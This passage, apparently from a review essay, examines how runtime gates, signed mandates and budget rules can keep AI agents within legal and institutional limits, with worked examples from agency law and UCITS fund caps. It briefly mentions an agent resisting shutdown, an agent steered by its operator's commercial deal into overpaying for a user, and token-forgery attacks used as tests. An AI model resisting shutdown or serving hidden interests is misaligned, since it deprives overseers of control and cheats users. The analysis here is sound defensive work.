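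Many legal requirements concern the order of events, though, such as a UK director's duty to declare an interest before the company enters into a deal. Agent-C, the gate that Kamath and colleagues built, has a language for such rules, with forms including *before*, *after* and *forall*. For deals in which a director has an interest, the rule would translate into logic as

∀*t* [ *sign*(*d*) at *t* → ∃*t′* < *t* : *declare*(*d*) at *t′* ]

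In words, whenever the company signs deal *d*, someone must have declared the interest in *d* earlier. Without the repeated *d*, one declaration in January would clear every deal for the rest of the year. VIGIL's language has a similar feature, which could also catch an agent that signs version 4 of a contract when the board approved version 3.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the session record and passes the record and the policy to Z3, a constraint solver. Z3 checks whether any continuation of the session could satisfy the policy. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, Agent-C records an error, which the model sees on its next turn.

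Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated retail and airline customer service. Without guardrails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 conformed to the policy on an average of 80.56% of tasks, ordinary and adversarial combined. With Agent-C, they conformed on 100%. Without guardrails, both models conformed on more than 90% of ordinary retail tasks, about 70% of ordinary airline tasks, and between 24% and 78% of adversarial tasks.

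The 100% result follows largely from the design. Agent-C refuses every call that would break the encoded rules, so an agent it checks can break them only if the software has a bug. The result is good evidence that the software works, but not that the rules match the written policy. The refund rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", but the policy requires an existing gift card. Unless the refund tool makes its own check, an invented identifier containing that text would pass.

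Conforming to the rules is also different from completing the task, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rule against acting. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 properly completed 80% of the ordinary retail tasks and 44% of the airline ones, a few percentage points more than without it.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, chosen so that violations often depended on several steps. Two of the alternatives, AgentSpec and Progent, are gates that mostly check one call at a time. The third was Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge that read the whole run.

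| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms on 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's lead almost disappeared on two other benchmarks, where most violations were visible in a single call. An institution whose only limits are caps on individual payments would therefore gain little from a temporal language.

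VIGIL uses a language model to draft the formal rules from written specifications, and Z3 then makes each decision. Drafting took about 4 seconds of an average 4.4-second run. For a legal limit, it would be better for someone to review the rule once and keep it fixed, which would also remove most of the delay.

### Requiring a proof for each trade

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter gate for financial firms, the Lean-Agent Protocol. Compliance officers write their policies in English, and Harmonic's AI model Aristotle translates them into Lean. When a trading agent proposes an order, software uses the order and the current state of the accounts to write a mathematical statement that the order satisfies the policy. The order goes out only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms a proof of that statement.

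Like the verifier that Heydari and Leowald propose, such a proof covers only the policy as encoded. One of Rashie's sample policies forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If *C* is that capital and *v* is the value of a trade, the sentence could mean either of two things:

*v* ≤ 0.10 × *C*  (each trade separately)

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≤ 0.10 × *C*  (all of the day's trades together)

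With $100 million of capital, three trades of $6 million satisfy the first version and break the second. Lean would accept either version, and the kernel would correctly confirm proofs about whichever one Aristotle wrote.

Rashie acknowledges that the output is correct only "relative to the formalized problem statement", yet concludes that the design neutralises the risk of "hallucinated compliance". The evidence comes from mathematics, where Aristotle sometimes confused sequences that strictly decrease with sequences that may stay level. Lean rejected the resulting proofs, and Aristotle repaired them. Lean can catch a false step in a proof, but it can't catch a cap formalised with the wrong meaning, because that error doesn't make any proof fail.

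The facts can also change after the check. Rashie's sample order is for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price, so it contains no price and the gate has to use a recent quote. At $199 a share, the order comes to $9.95 million, just under a $10 million limit. If the price reaches $201 before the trade executes, the firm spends $10.05 million. The proof is still valid because it used the quoted price. The firm could avoid this by allowing only orders that specify a maximum price.

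Rashie puts the time for each check in the Lean-Agent Protocol at about 5 microseconds but reports no measurements of the protocol. The figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, where a model of Cedar written in Lean took that long on average to evaluate an access request. Those tests timed an existing program, whereas the protocol would need a new proof for each order, along with up-to-date figures for the firm's capital. Proving a single comparison may still be very fast, but the Cedar tests don't establish that.

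For a simple cap, a proof adds little to an ordinary comparison of two numbers. Proofs are more useful for claims about a whole policy. Rashie reports that Amazon used Lean to prove that, in Cedar, a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, whatever order the software evaluates them in. A bank might prove that no combination of its delegations lets an employee approve a payment to themselves. It could do that once, before deployment, and use ordinary code for the daily checks.

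The legal argument for requiring a proof also overstates the law. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Rashie argues that a filter catching 99.9% of bad orders would fail this rule because it guarantees nothing. But the rule, as Rashie quotes it, requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, which is less than certainty. Comparing each order with the thresholds is still the obvious way to comply, with or without a proof.

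### What a gate can enforce in principle

Some duties are beyond any gate, however well someone encodes them. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of programs that watch a system's actions and stop it before a violation. They can enforce only safety properties. A policy *P* is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it does so at some definite step, after which nothing can put it right:

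if σ ∉ *P*, there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

Here σ[..*i*] is the run up to step *i*. The thresholds in Rule 15c3-5 have this form because a particular order takes the firm over its limit and no later event undoes the breach. A gate can refuse that order.

A gate may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it doesn't control the final step that violates it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates actions a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. For example, a fund with 9.8% of its money in one company may go over a 10% limit because that company's shares rise. There was no order for the gate to block, but it can detect the breach and refuse further purchases.

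Duties to do something eventually are harder to check. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many US states have adopted, a trustee must "promptly" respond to a beneficiary's reasonable request for information. A trustee who hasn't answered after ten days could still answer on the eleventh, so no finite record can show a violation until someone decides how long "promptly" allows. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good must eventually happen a liveness property. Schneider explains that adding a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property. The Code sets such a limit for another duty, requiring a new trustee to notify certain beneficiaries within 60 days of accepting the role.

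A deadline makes the breach detectable, but a gate can't prevent it, because time passes even while the gate refuses actions. Schneider notes that limits counted in steps are enforceable, unlike limits counted in seconds. The trustee's gate could refuse every other action until the agent sends the notice. Xiao and colleagues' gate supports such rules, though an agent that stops working would still miss the deadline.

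The gate could also send the notice itself. Basin and colleagues cite research on monitors that insert actions as well as stop them. Automatic sending is fine for a routine notice, but a gate needs delegated authority to make a payment. Often the best option is to alert a member of staff a week or two before the deadline.

Some duties can be judged only by comparing several runs of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of noninterference, a rule that secret inputs must make no difference to what outsiders observe. Suppose a bank learns of a planned takeover while advising the target company, and its trading agent then buys shares in the target. The bank must not let that knowledge influence its own trading, but the record of the purchase cannot show whether it did. That depends on what the agent would have done without the information. Loyalty is difficult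 to check for the same reason, since it depends on whether the fiduciary would have acted differently without its own interest.

Other comparisons are statistical, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs. Whether a system meets that limit can't be judged from a single response. Similarly, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and a refusal that looks reasonable on its own may be part of a discriminatory pattern that is visible only across thousands of applications.

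In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, an ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *systems*, each represented by all the runs it can produce. A gate can check only one run at a time, and only up to the present.

Institutions can work around this with a stricter rule that a gate can enforce. The bank could bar its trading agent from opening advisory files, or from buying shares in any company on a restricted list. The second rule also blocks trades the bank would have made anyway. Schneider warns about this drawback and points out that a policy forbidding everything would satisfy any safety property.

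### False blocks

Basin and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to stop runs that break the policy (soundness) and leave compliant runs alone (transparency). A gate that refuses too many actions can look very safe in a test that measures only soundness.

Xiao and colleagues compared a symbolic gate with a second language model that judged every call. Agents behaved correctly on 98% of the forbidden tasks under either check. But they completed only 24% of the permitted tasks under the judge, compared with 90% under the gate and 91% with no check. A newer judge would probably do better. Li and colleagues' judge raised few false alarms, but it missed a third of the violations.

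Symbolic gates also block actions they should allow, often because of a translation error. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a specification restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model that drafted the formal rule left out "bulk". VIGIL therefore flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

VIGIL's false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious burden in ordinary use. Nearly half of the test runs contained violations, but the share should be far smaller in a working institution. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and 10 of them break a rule. At VIGIL's measured rates, the gate would catch nine or ten of those and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 990. Roughly nine in ten alerts would be false, and staff would be likely to start approving flagged tasks without checking them.

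Blocking an action can also cause a breach if the institution has a duty to take it. If a trust's tax bill is due today and the gate holds the payment because it exceeds a monthly limit, the trust pays its tax late. Schneider shows that refusing extra actions never violates a safety property, so an institution can safely put several gates in a row when all its limits are caps and prohibitions.

### When the gate lacks a fact

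A missing record can make a gate block a lawful action or allow an unlawful one. VIGIL assumes its record of a run is complete, so it treats anything unrecorded as not having happened. A gate for company contracts that made the same assumption would block a lawful signature if nobody had recorded the board's approval. It would also allow an unlawful signature if nobody had recorded a director's interest in the contract, and that error is worse because nobody would get an alert.

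A more careful gate would distinguish "no" from "unknown", and could then check whether the missing fact affects the answer. For example, the fund described earlier has a 10% limit and holds £18 million in one company's shares. The agent wants to buy more of them with the fund's cash, but a data feed has failed, so the gate has only a range for the fund's total value, £190 million to £210 million.

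| Proposed purchase | Possible share of the fund afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £0.5 million | 8.8% to 9.7% | Allow |
| £1.5 million | 9.3% to 10.3% | Refer to a person |
| £4 million | 10.5% to 11.6% | Block |

Only the middle order needs a person to review it. A sale of the shares at the market price could go ahead no matter how uncertain the fund's total value was, because if the cash stays in the fund, the sale can only reduce the percentage of the fund held in those shares.

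Sometimes the gate has the facts but can't finish the calculation. Kamath and colleagues gave Z3 two minutes for each check, and Agent-C discards any call for which the solver doesn't return a positive answer. That default is sensible for an irreversible payment but poor for an order that reduces a fund's risk in a falling market. The log should record whether the check proved the action unlawful or only failed to prove it lawful, because an auditor would want to know the difference. Rashie labels an action "refuted" whenever the kernel cannot verify a proof, so that label doesn't separate the two cases. Xiao and colleagues' gate makes a related distinction by reporting separately whether the agent broke a rule or something around it failed, such as a service that should have supplied a valid authorisation.

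The facts behind a check can also change before the action takes effect. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data its tools use. If two agents pay from one account containing £5,000, each could propose a £4,000 payment and pass the check before either payment goes through. Agents that share a limit therefore need a shared counter. Referring an action to a person lengthens the delay between check and effect. If the charity's treasurer approves a payment three hours after the agent proposed it, the gate has to run its tests again before releasing the money.

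## Delegated authority as a signed and limited mandate

A gate can apply a limit only after someone with the power to set it has done so. The treasurer who approves a payment above the charity's monthly limit likewise needs authority to approve it, and the gate needs a record of that authority. Agency law had rules for giving, passing on and withdrawing authority long before anyone delegated work to software. Several recent designs borrow from it by recording an AI agent's mandate in a signed file that a gate can check.

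### Actual and apparent authority

An agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and it also covers the incidental acts that a task requires. The agent may have to interpret a lot. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without identifying the platform, the customers or the kinds of deal the agent may make. A human agent would have to interpret this instruction reasonably, and might have to ask the principal for clarification.

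An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised to act. The agent's act then binds the principal. Suppose a company employs a purchasing manager and privately tells them never to spend more than £5,000 on one order. A supplier that has filled the manager's orders for years then receives one for £8,000. The manager has no actual authority to place it, but the company gave them a job that normally carries such authority, so the company will probably have to pay. It can then try to recover its loss from the manager.

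The result would probably be the same if an AI agent sent the order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody yet knows how agency doctrines will adapt to autonomous software. But if a court follows DeMott and treats the software as an instrument, the order is the company's own. The paper also discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada denied liability for wrong information from its website chatbot and lost because the chatbot was part of its website. The passenger's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't settle how apparent authority applies to software, but it does suggest that it is a poor defence to argue that the software wasn't allowed to do what it did.

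The US government generally has a much better defence when its representatives exceed their authority. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers asked a local committee acting for a government-owned insurer about insuring 460 acres of spring wheat. They explained that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which they had earlier planted with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable, and drought then destroyed most of it. The insurer's regulations excluded reseeded land, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that it did not have to pay. Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has exceeded their authority, even if the representative didn't know about the limit. If a federal agency's AI agent gave the same advice today, the farmers would presumably lose again.

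The regulations in *Merrill* had appeared in the Federal Register, which legally gave everyone notice of them, but a supplier can't look up a limit that exists only in a company's software. Such a limit protects the company as long as the gate stops any order that exceeds it. If the gate fails or the agent gets around it, the company may have to honour the order.

### Showing the limit to the other side

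A company can reduce this risk by telling the supplier about the limit, since a supplier that knows an agent may spend only £5,000 cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend £8,000. South and colleagues propose doing this automatically by extending OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons and app permissions, so that an AI agent carries three linked tokens. An ID token identifies the user, an agent-ID token describes the software, and a delegation token, which the user signs, records what the agent may do and until when. The supplier's system can check all three before accepting an order.

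South and colleagues argue that outsiders would then have less need to rely on appearances. This works only if suppliers check the tokens, which an institution can't assume. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, helps somewhat by letting parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors. A party that skips the procedure may be unable to hold the other party to an error the procedure would have caught. But an order above the agent's limit isn't obviously an "error". It would be safer for the supply contract to require a named person's approval for any order above £5,000.

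Disclosure also weakens a buyer's bargaining position, because the spending limit shows the seller how much the buyer could pay. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which let the holder share only part of a signed record. Ideally, the seller would learn only that this order is within the agent's authority.

### What a mandate contains

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a mandate in the most detail. Mandato is a gate between an AI agent and its tools, which accept requests only from the gate. Racioppi modelled its mandates on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, under which one person acts in another's name. The table shows the mandate's fields filled in for the charity's invoice agent.

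| Field | What it records | The charity's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique reference | Shelter payments, no. 1 |
| Principal | Who grants the authority, with a verified identity | The charity |
| Agent | The software's cryptographic key, deployment and model version | The invoice agent |
| Scope | Permitted tools, limits on their parameters, whether a person must confirm, and any quota | Pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a month, without confirmation |
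| Conditions | Circumstances such as time of day and declared purpose | Weekdays, for the winter shelter |
| Validity | Start and end dates | 1 November to 31 March |
| Delegation policy | Whether the agent may issue sub-mandates, and to how many levels | None |
| Signature | The principal's digital signature over all the other fields | Signed on the charity's behalf |

Because the agent field includes the model version, a charity that switches to a new model would presumably have to sign a new mandate. That is inconvenient, but it gives the board a reason to test the new model before signing.

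The scope consists of one or more grants. Each grant has an oversight class: *auto* lets the action proceed, *confirm* requires a person's approval, and *forbid* refuses it. A grant is admissible for a proposed action if the signatures are valid, the dates and conditions hold, the tool and its parameters match, and the quota has not run out. The decision is then:

- **Permit** if at least one admissible grant is *auto*.
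- **Escalate** to a person if none is *auto* but at least one is *confirm*.
- **Deny** in every other case.

This decision doesn't involve a language model. The gate also denies anything the mandate doesn't mention, so the principal doesn't have to think of every possible misuse.

The order of the rules affects how a board should write its grants. In the earlier example, the gate referred a £4,200 payment to the treasurer because it would exceed the £20,000 monthly limit. If the grant in the table were the only one, Mandato would deny the payment, because a grant with too little quota left is not admissible. To get the referral, the board has to add a second grant that allows payments to approved suppliers up to, say, £10,000 with confirmation. A £3,000 payment early in the month would then go through under the first grant, while the £4,200 payment, or one for £8,000, would go to the treasurer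 under the second.

Under the rule as Racioppi writes it, a *forbid* grant does not block a payment that also matches an *auto* grant. Suppose the board adds a grant that forbids payments to a director's company that is also on the list of approved suppliers. A £3,000 payment to the company matches both grants, so the gate permits it. Cedar avoids this problem because its prohibitions always take priority. A board using Mandato's rule would have to take the company off the supplier list to block such payments.

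Racioppi's system is still under construction, and *Mandato* sets targets for future tests but reports no measurements. One target is to add no more than 5% to a tool's usual running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Racioppi also calls the legal reading of these mandates "an alignment claim, not settled doctrine". One difficulty is that software cannot be a party to a contract of mandate, because it is not a legal person. A court might still accept the signed file as good evidence of what the institution had authorised, which would be useful in a dispute with an employee or a software supplier.

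Somebody also has to write the grants correctly. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe the permissions in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and review the result. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's folders but not its financial ones, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". If the rules allow everything else in the project, the agent will be able to open the 2024 accounts when they are added. A reviewer could easily miss this, since the rule blocks the only financial folder that exists when they approve it.

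### Approving one payment above the limit

An agent will sometimes have a good reason to propose an action outside its mandate. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe how a payment system from their company, ChainIT, would handle this. In their scenario, a finance director called Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She gives a procurement agent a much smaller mandate. It can pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. (The agent's monthly limit and the threshold for a second approver are separate rules that happen to use the same figure.)

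The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor by itself. It then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, which would exceed both of its limits and violate its restriction to approved vendors. The mandate lets it propose such a payment but not make it. Jane can approve the payment under her own authority, but because it exceeds $25,000, a second person must also approve it.

The approval covers only that payment. The software computes a digest, a short code that depends on every material detail of the transaction, and both people approve that digest. If someone changes the vendor's bank account afterwards, the digest changes and the approvals no longer apply. Otherwise, the system rechecks the policy and issues a single-use credential. The agent's mandate does not change, so the system tests its next proposal against the same $5,000 and $25,000 limits.

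This separation is sensible because if approving a $50,000 payment raised the agent's standing limit to $50,000, one hurried approval could undo a limit that the company had set carefully. But a vendor that has received ten large orders through the agent, and been paid for all of them, might reasonably believe that the agent has authority to place the eleventh. To avoid creating this apparent authority, the company could include the approvers' names on each large order.

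### Approving an act afterwards

A principal can ratify, or adopt, an unauthorised act after it has happened, with the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. The principal must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction, so a company cannot keep the £8,000 of laptops and refuse to pay for them. A company can also ratify by conduct, for example by using laptops that it knows the agent had no authority to order. A US government official can ratify an unauthorised commitment only if they have the power to make such commitments.

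Mandato lets a principal "ratify" an action that the gate denied or escalated. The gate adds a signed record of the approval to its log without altering the original entry. Keeping both entries is good practice, but a payment that the gate blocked never took place, so approving it is permission to pay now, not ratification in the legal sense. Legal ratification matters for unauthorized actions that got past the gate, perhaps because of a mistake in the rules. An institution that finds such an action in its log should decide quickly whether to accept or reject the transaction, because continuing to take the benefits may count as ratification.

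### Withdrawing authority

A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract with the agent. A human agent's actual authority ends when they learn of the revocation. With software, the revocation has to reach every gate that might accept the mandate.

Racioppi has the principal sign a revocation that cites the mandate's identifier, and the system distributes it to the gates. A gate refuses to act if its list of revocations is too old. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which AI agents pass signed tokens to one another when they delegate work. It mostly avoids revocation by using mandates that expire in under an hour. This is simpler, but an agent that receives a 50-minute token at 10:00 can use it until 10:50 even if the principal changes their mind at 10:05. That delay may be fine for web searches, but it is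 long for payments. Blackburn and colleagues let low-risk payments rely on a recent record of the mandate's status and require a live check for high-risk ones. A similar gap arises when authority lapses after a claim is assessed but before it is paid.

Revoking an agent's mandate may not end its apparent authority, even if the revocation reaches every gate immediately. A supplier that has dealt with the agent for a year can keep relying on the agent's authority until the supplier has reason to think that authority has ended. The institution therefore has to notify its regular counterparties as well as update its own software.

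Authority can also end without anybody revoking it. Kolt cites the Restatement's rule that it may end when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the act done. For example, a company may have authorised an agent to buy parts for a factory that has since burned down. The mandate's signature and dates would still be valid, so a gate would keep approving the orders until a person intervened.

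### Passing authority to other agents

AI agents often divide a task among other agents. Under the Restatement, as Kolt summarises it, a human agent can appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Trustees have their own rules on delegation, and some public decisions belong to a particular official who cannot delegate them.

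Mandato's delegation policy is an explicit setting that records whether the principal consents to sub-mandates. If it allows them, each one must be at least as narrow as its parent, because a basic principle of agency is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. A sub-mandate may cover only tools and amounts that the parent covers, must keep all of the parent's conditions, and cannot outlast the parent. An action that needs a person's confirmation under the parent also needs it under the sub-mandate. The gate checks every link in the chain back to the principal.

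AIP applies the same principle. In one of Prakash's examples, an organisation gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5.00. The coordinator gives a research agent $0.50 and permission to search and browse, and the research agent gives a temporary helper $0.10 and permission only to search. Prakash tried 600 attacks of six kinds, such as forging a token, using an expired one or claiming a tool the delegating agent had not granted. AIP rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but could not detect when an agent delegated through too many levels or omitted the reason for delegating.

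Narrowing has a serious gap when the limit is an amount that agents can use up. Suppose an agent with a limit of £100 issues three sub-mandates of £50 each. Every sub-mandate is narrower than its parent, so all three pass the check, but together they allow £150 of spending. In symbols, if *B* is the parent's limit and *b*₁, *b*₂, … , *b*ₙ are the limits of its sub-mandates, narrowing requires

*b*ᵢ ≤ *B*  for each *i*

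and places no limit on the sum. Permission to search works differently, since one agent's search doesn't use up another's permission.

None of Prakash's six kinds of attack tests this case, because every token is genuine and correctly narrowed. Prakash explains that AIP's budgets are ceilings for individual tokens, not running balances, and that the software running the agents must control total spending. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation among Mandato's open design questions. Under either design, narrowing does not protect an institution's budget.

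### Dividing the budget

The remedy is to divide the parent's budget instead of copying it. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require the budgets of all the sub-agents to add up to no more than the parent's. A rule in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts *c*, the amount that the parent spends itself:

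*c* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

An agent with a limit of £100 could keep £10 and issue sub-mandates of £40, £30 and £20. The agent with £40 could divide its share again under the same rule. If every agent obeys the rule and stays within its own budget, total spending can't exceed £100, however many levels there are.

Ye and Tan tested their version on 50 research tasks, each carried out by three AI agents in turn. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. In one task, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A single call to the model can exceed the budget because its token count is known only after it finishes. Most payments don't have this problem because the amount is known beforehand, but the gate should count a payment with a variable price at the maximum it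 could cost.

Dividing a budget can also leave money with agents that don't need it. If three agents receive £30 each and one needs £45, it has to stop even though the other two may have spent little. Ye and Tan return unused money to a shared pool when an agent finishes. Alternatively, all the agents can draw on one shared counter, as in ChainIT's system, which reserves the money for each payment before allowing it.

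A shared counter works only while the agents can reach it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that agents that lose contact with one another cannot all remain free to spend from a common balance. If £50 is left and two agents are out of contact, neither can tell whether the other has already spent it, so an agent working alone can safely spend only money that nobody else can use.

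Zhu and Wang also show how a correctly divided budget can be overspent when the software returns unused money to the pool. Suppose the budget covers two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the confirmation gets lost. After a while the software marks A as failed and returns A's share to the pool, and B uses it for another payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments on a budget for two, although each step seemed reasonable at the time.

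To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep a payment's money unavailable until there is reliable evidence of whether the payment went through. Their ledger always satisfies

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

where "quarantined" money belongs to payments with an unknown outcome. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the system writes the money off and never spends it again. An institution may therefore have to leave part of its budget unused, but it won't exceed the limit. The guarantee depends on every payment passing through a reliable gateway. Zhu and Wang checked the design with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in a working institution.

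### Do the usual tools of agency law still work?

Kolt argues that principals mainly control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and that these methods suit AI agents poorly.

A company can pay a salesperson commission so that both gain from a sale. Commission would not motivate an AI agent unless someone built it to value money, and an agent that valued its own funds would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which better incentives would not fix.

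Incentives can still influence the people and companies responsible for the agent. Kolt's notes mention two similar replies. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum pointed out that corporations are also hard to punish in the ways that deter people, yet the law penalises them anyway. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that companies that make AI systems may care a great deal about their reputation and could train their systems accordingly. A signed mandate helps because it identifies whoever chose the limits. A board can discipline a treasurer who gives an agent unlimited access to the bank account, though it would be unfair to blame the treasurer for an unforeseeable failure.

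Kolt worries that AI agents may act too fast, too often and too strangely for people to monitor. People would also be checking systems that institutions adopted because they outperform people. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they may have the same faults. This is a strong objection to relying on human review, but it matters less for the limits in a mandate. A gate can compare each payment's amount and payee with the mandate as quickly as the agent proposes it, without understanding the agent's reasons. Choices within the mandate are still hard to monitor. If an agent makes 3,000 permitted purchases a day, the gate can confirm that each was below the limit, but someone still has to find out whether the agent is choosing good suppliers.

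Enforcement is difficult because fines, prison and disgrace don't deter most software. Kolt adds that shutting an agent down may be expensive, and that a capable agent might resist. Ye and Tan accept that sanctions don't work on an agent that exists for only one task. Their system instead stops an agent that exceeds its budget and attributes the overspending to how the coordinating agent allocated the budget. Revoking a mandate also doesn't require the agent's cooperation, if only the gate holds the passwords and keys. However, a fund that revokes a trading agent's mandate halfway through a series of linked trades may be left with a risky position, so it should have a person ready to take over.

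Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. Both prices are within the user's limit, so a gate that checked only the mandate would allow the purchase.

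## Statutory caps and limits on powers

A company can sign a wider mandate for its AI agent, but it can't widen a limit set by statute. Many statutory limits are caps. A gate tests a cap by comparing two numbers, but of the cap's four parts, usually only the ceiling is simple. The other three are the quantity to measure, the unit the cap applies to (such as one borrower), and the time at which it applies.

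| Cap | Quantity | Unit | Time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU investment fund | Securities, as a share of the fund's assets | One issuer, with a corporate group counting as one | Continuously, at current values | 5%, or up to 10% in countries that allow it |
| US national bank | Loans and binding commitments, with several exclusions | One borrower, plus anyone the rules combine with it | When the bank makes the loan | 15% of capital and surplus, plus 10% with suitable collateral |
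| US broker | Orders sent to the market | Each customer, and the broker itself | Before each order | Whatever the broker sets |
| The charity's agent | Payments | The agent | Each calendar month | £20,000 |

Changing a ceiling usually means changing one number. In 1982 Congress raised the basic limit on a national bank's loans to one borrower from 10% to 15%, according to *Lending Limits*, a 1995 rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Most of the work in coding such a rule goes into the other three parts.

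### How much a fund may hold in one issuer

A UCITS is a type of investment fund that can sell to the public throughout the European Union once one member state has authorised it. The European Union's *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the UCITS Directive, governs these funds. Article 52 says that a fund may invest at most 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. A member state may raise this to 10%, but the holdings above 5% must then add up to no more than 40% of the fund. If *w*ᵢ is the share of the fund in issuer *i*, the two tests are:

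*w*ᵢ ≤ 0.10  for every issuer *i*

the sum of every *w*ᵢ above 0.05 ≤ 0.40

Suppose a £200 million fund in such a country holds £18 million, or 9%, in each of four companies and £9 million, or 4.5%, in a fifth. The four large holdings add up to 36%, and the fifth is too small to count. The fund's AI agent proposes to spend £2 million of cash on more shares in the fifth company. That holding would rise to 5.5%, well below 10%, but all of it would then count towards the total, which would reach 41.5%, so the gate has to block the order.

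The total jumps because a holding counts either in full or not at all. The agent could spend £1 million on the fifth company, taking that holding to exactly 5%, without adding anything to the total, but one more share would add the entire holding. A gate that looked up only the company named in the order would miss the jump, so it needs the whole portfolio for every purchase.

It also needs data on which companies belong to the same group. The European Union's current text treats companies that consolidate their accounts as a single issuer. If two of the four large companies belong to one group, the fund has 18% in one issuer and has broken the 10% limit, unless its member state opts to allow 20% within a group. Orders and price feeds identify securities, so someone has to maintain a record of each security's issuer and each issuer's group. A merger can make that record out of date overnight.

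Other limits overlap with this one. A fund might hold 9% of its assets in a bank's shares, 8% on deposit with the same bank and 4% in exposure to it through uncleared derivatives. Each figure is within its own limit, but together they come to 21%, and Article 52 allows only 20% for that combination. Government bonds have a higher limit of up to 35%, and they don't count towards the 40%. Catala was built to express general rules and exceptions like these. A coder also has to know which options the fund's member state has adopted.

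The Directive covers one case in which a fact is missing. A fund may buy no more than 10% of an issuer's debt securities, but it may disregard that limit if the total amount cannot be calculated at the time of purchase. A gate that blocked every such purchase would be stricter than the law. A well-designed gate would still distinguish a total that nobody can calculate from one that is missing because a data feed has failed.

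### When prices cause the breach

The fund can also exceed the 40% limit without placing an order. Suppose it still has 4.5% of its assets in the fifth company, whose shares then rise by 15% while nothing else changes. The holding is now worth £10.35 million in a fund worth £201.35 million, which is 5.1%. It therefore counts towards the limit, and the total becomes 40.9%.

Under Article 57, a fund that breaches a limit for reasons beyond its control must make correcting the breach a priority when it sells assets, "taking due account of the interests of its unit-holders" (its investors). The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify which assets to sell.

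Software can calculate the options. One is to sell about £283,000 of the fifth company's shares, which would bring that holding down to 5%, so it would no longer count. The other is to sell about £1.8 million of shares in the other four. A manager has to judge whether the smaller sale is better, because if the fifth company's shares rarely trade, selling quickly might push the price down and cost investors more than waiting would.

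A fund that sits very close to the limit will have this problem often. Oliva, Ventura and Lago-Fernández (2025), in *Multi-objective Portfolio Optimization Via Gradient Descent*, had software choose a portfolio of US shares that would lose as little as possible on the worst days. They gave it a simplified version of the UCITS limits as penalties:

score = expected loss on the worst days + λ₁ × (excess over 10%) + λ₂ × (excess over 40%)

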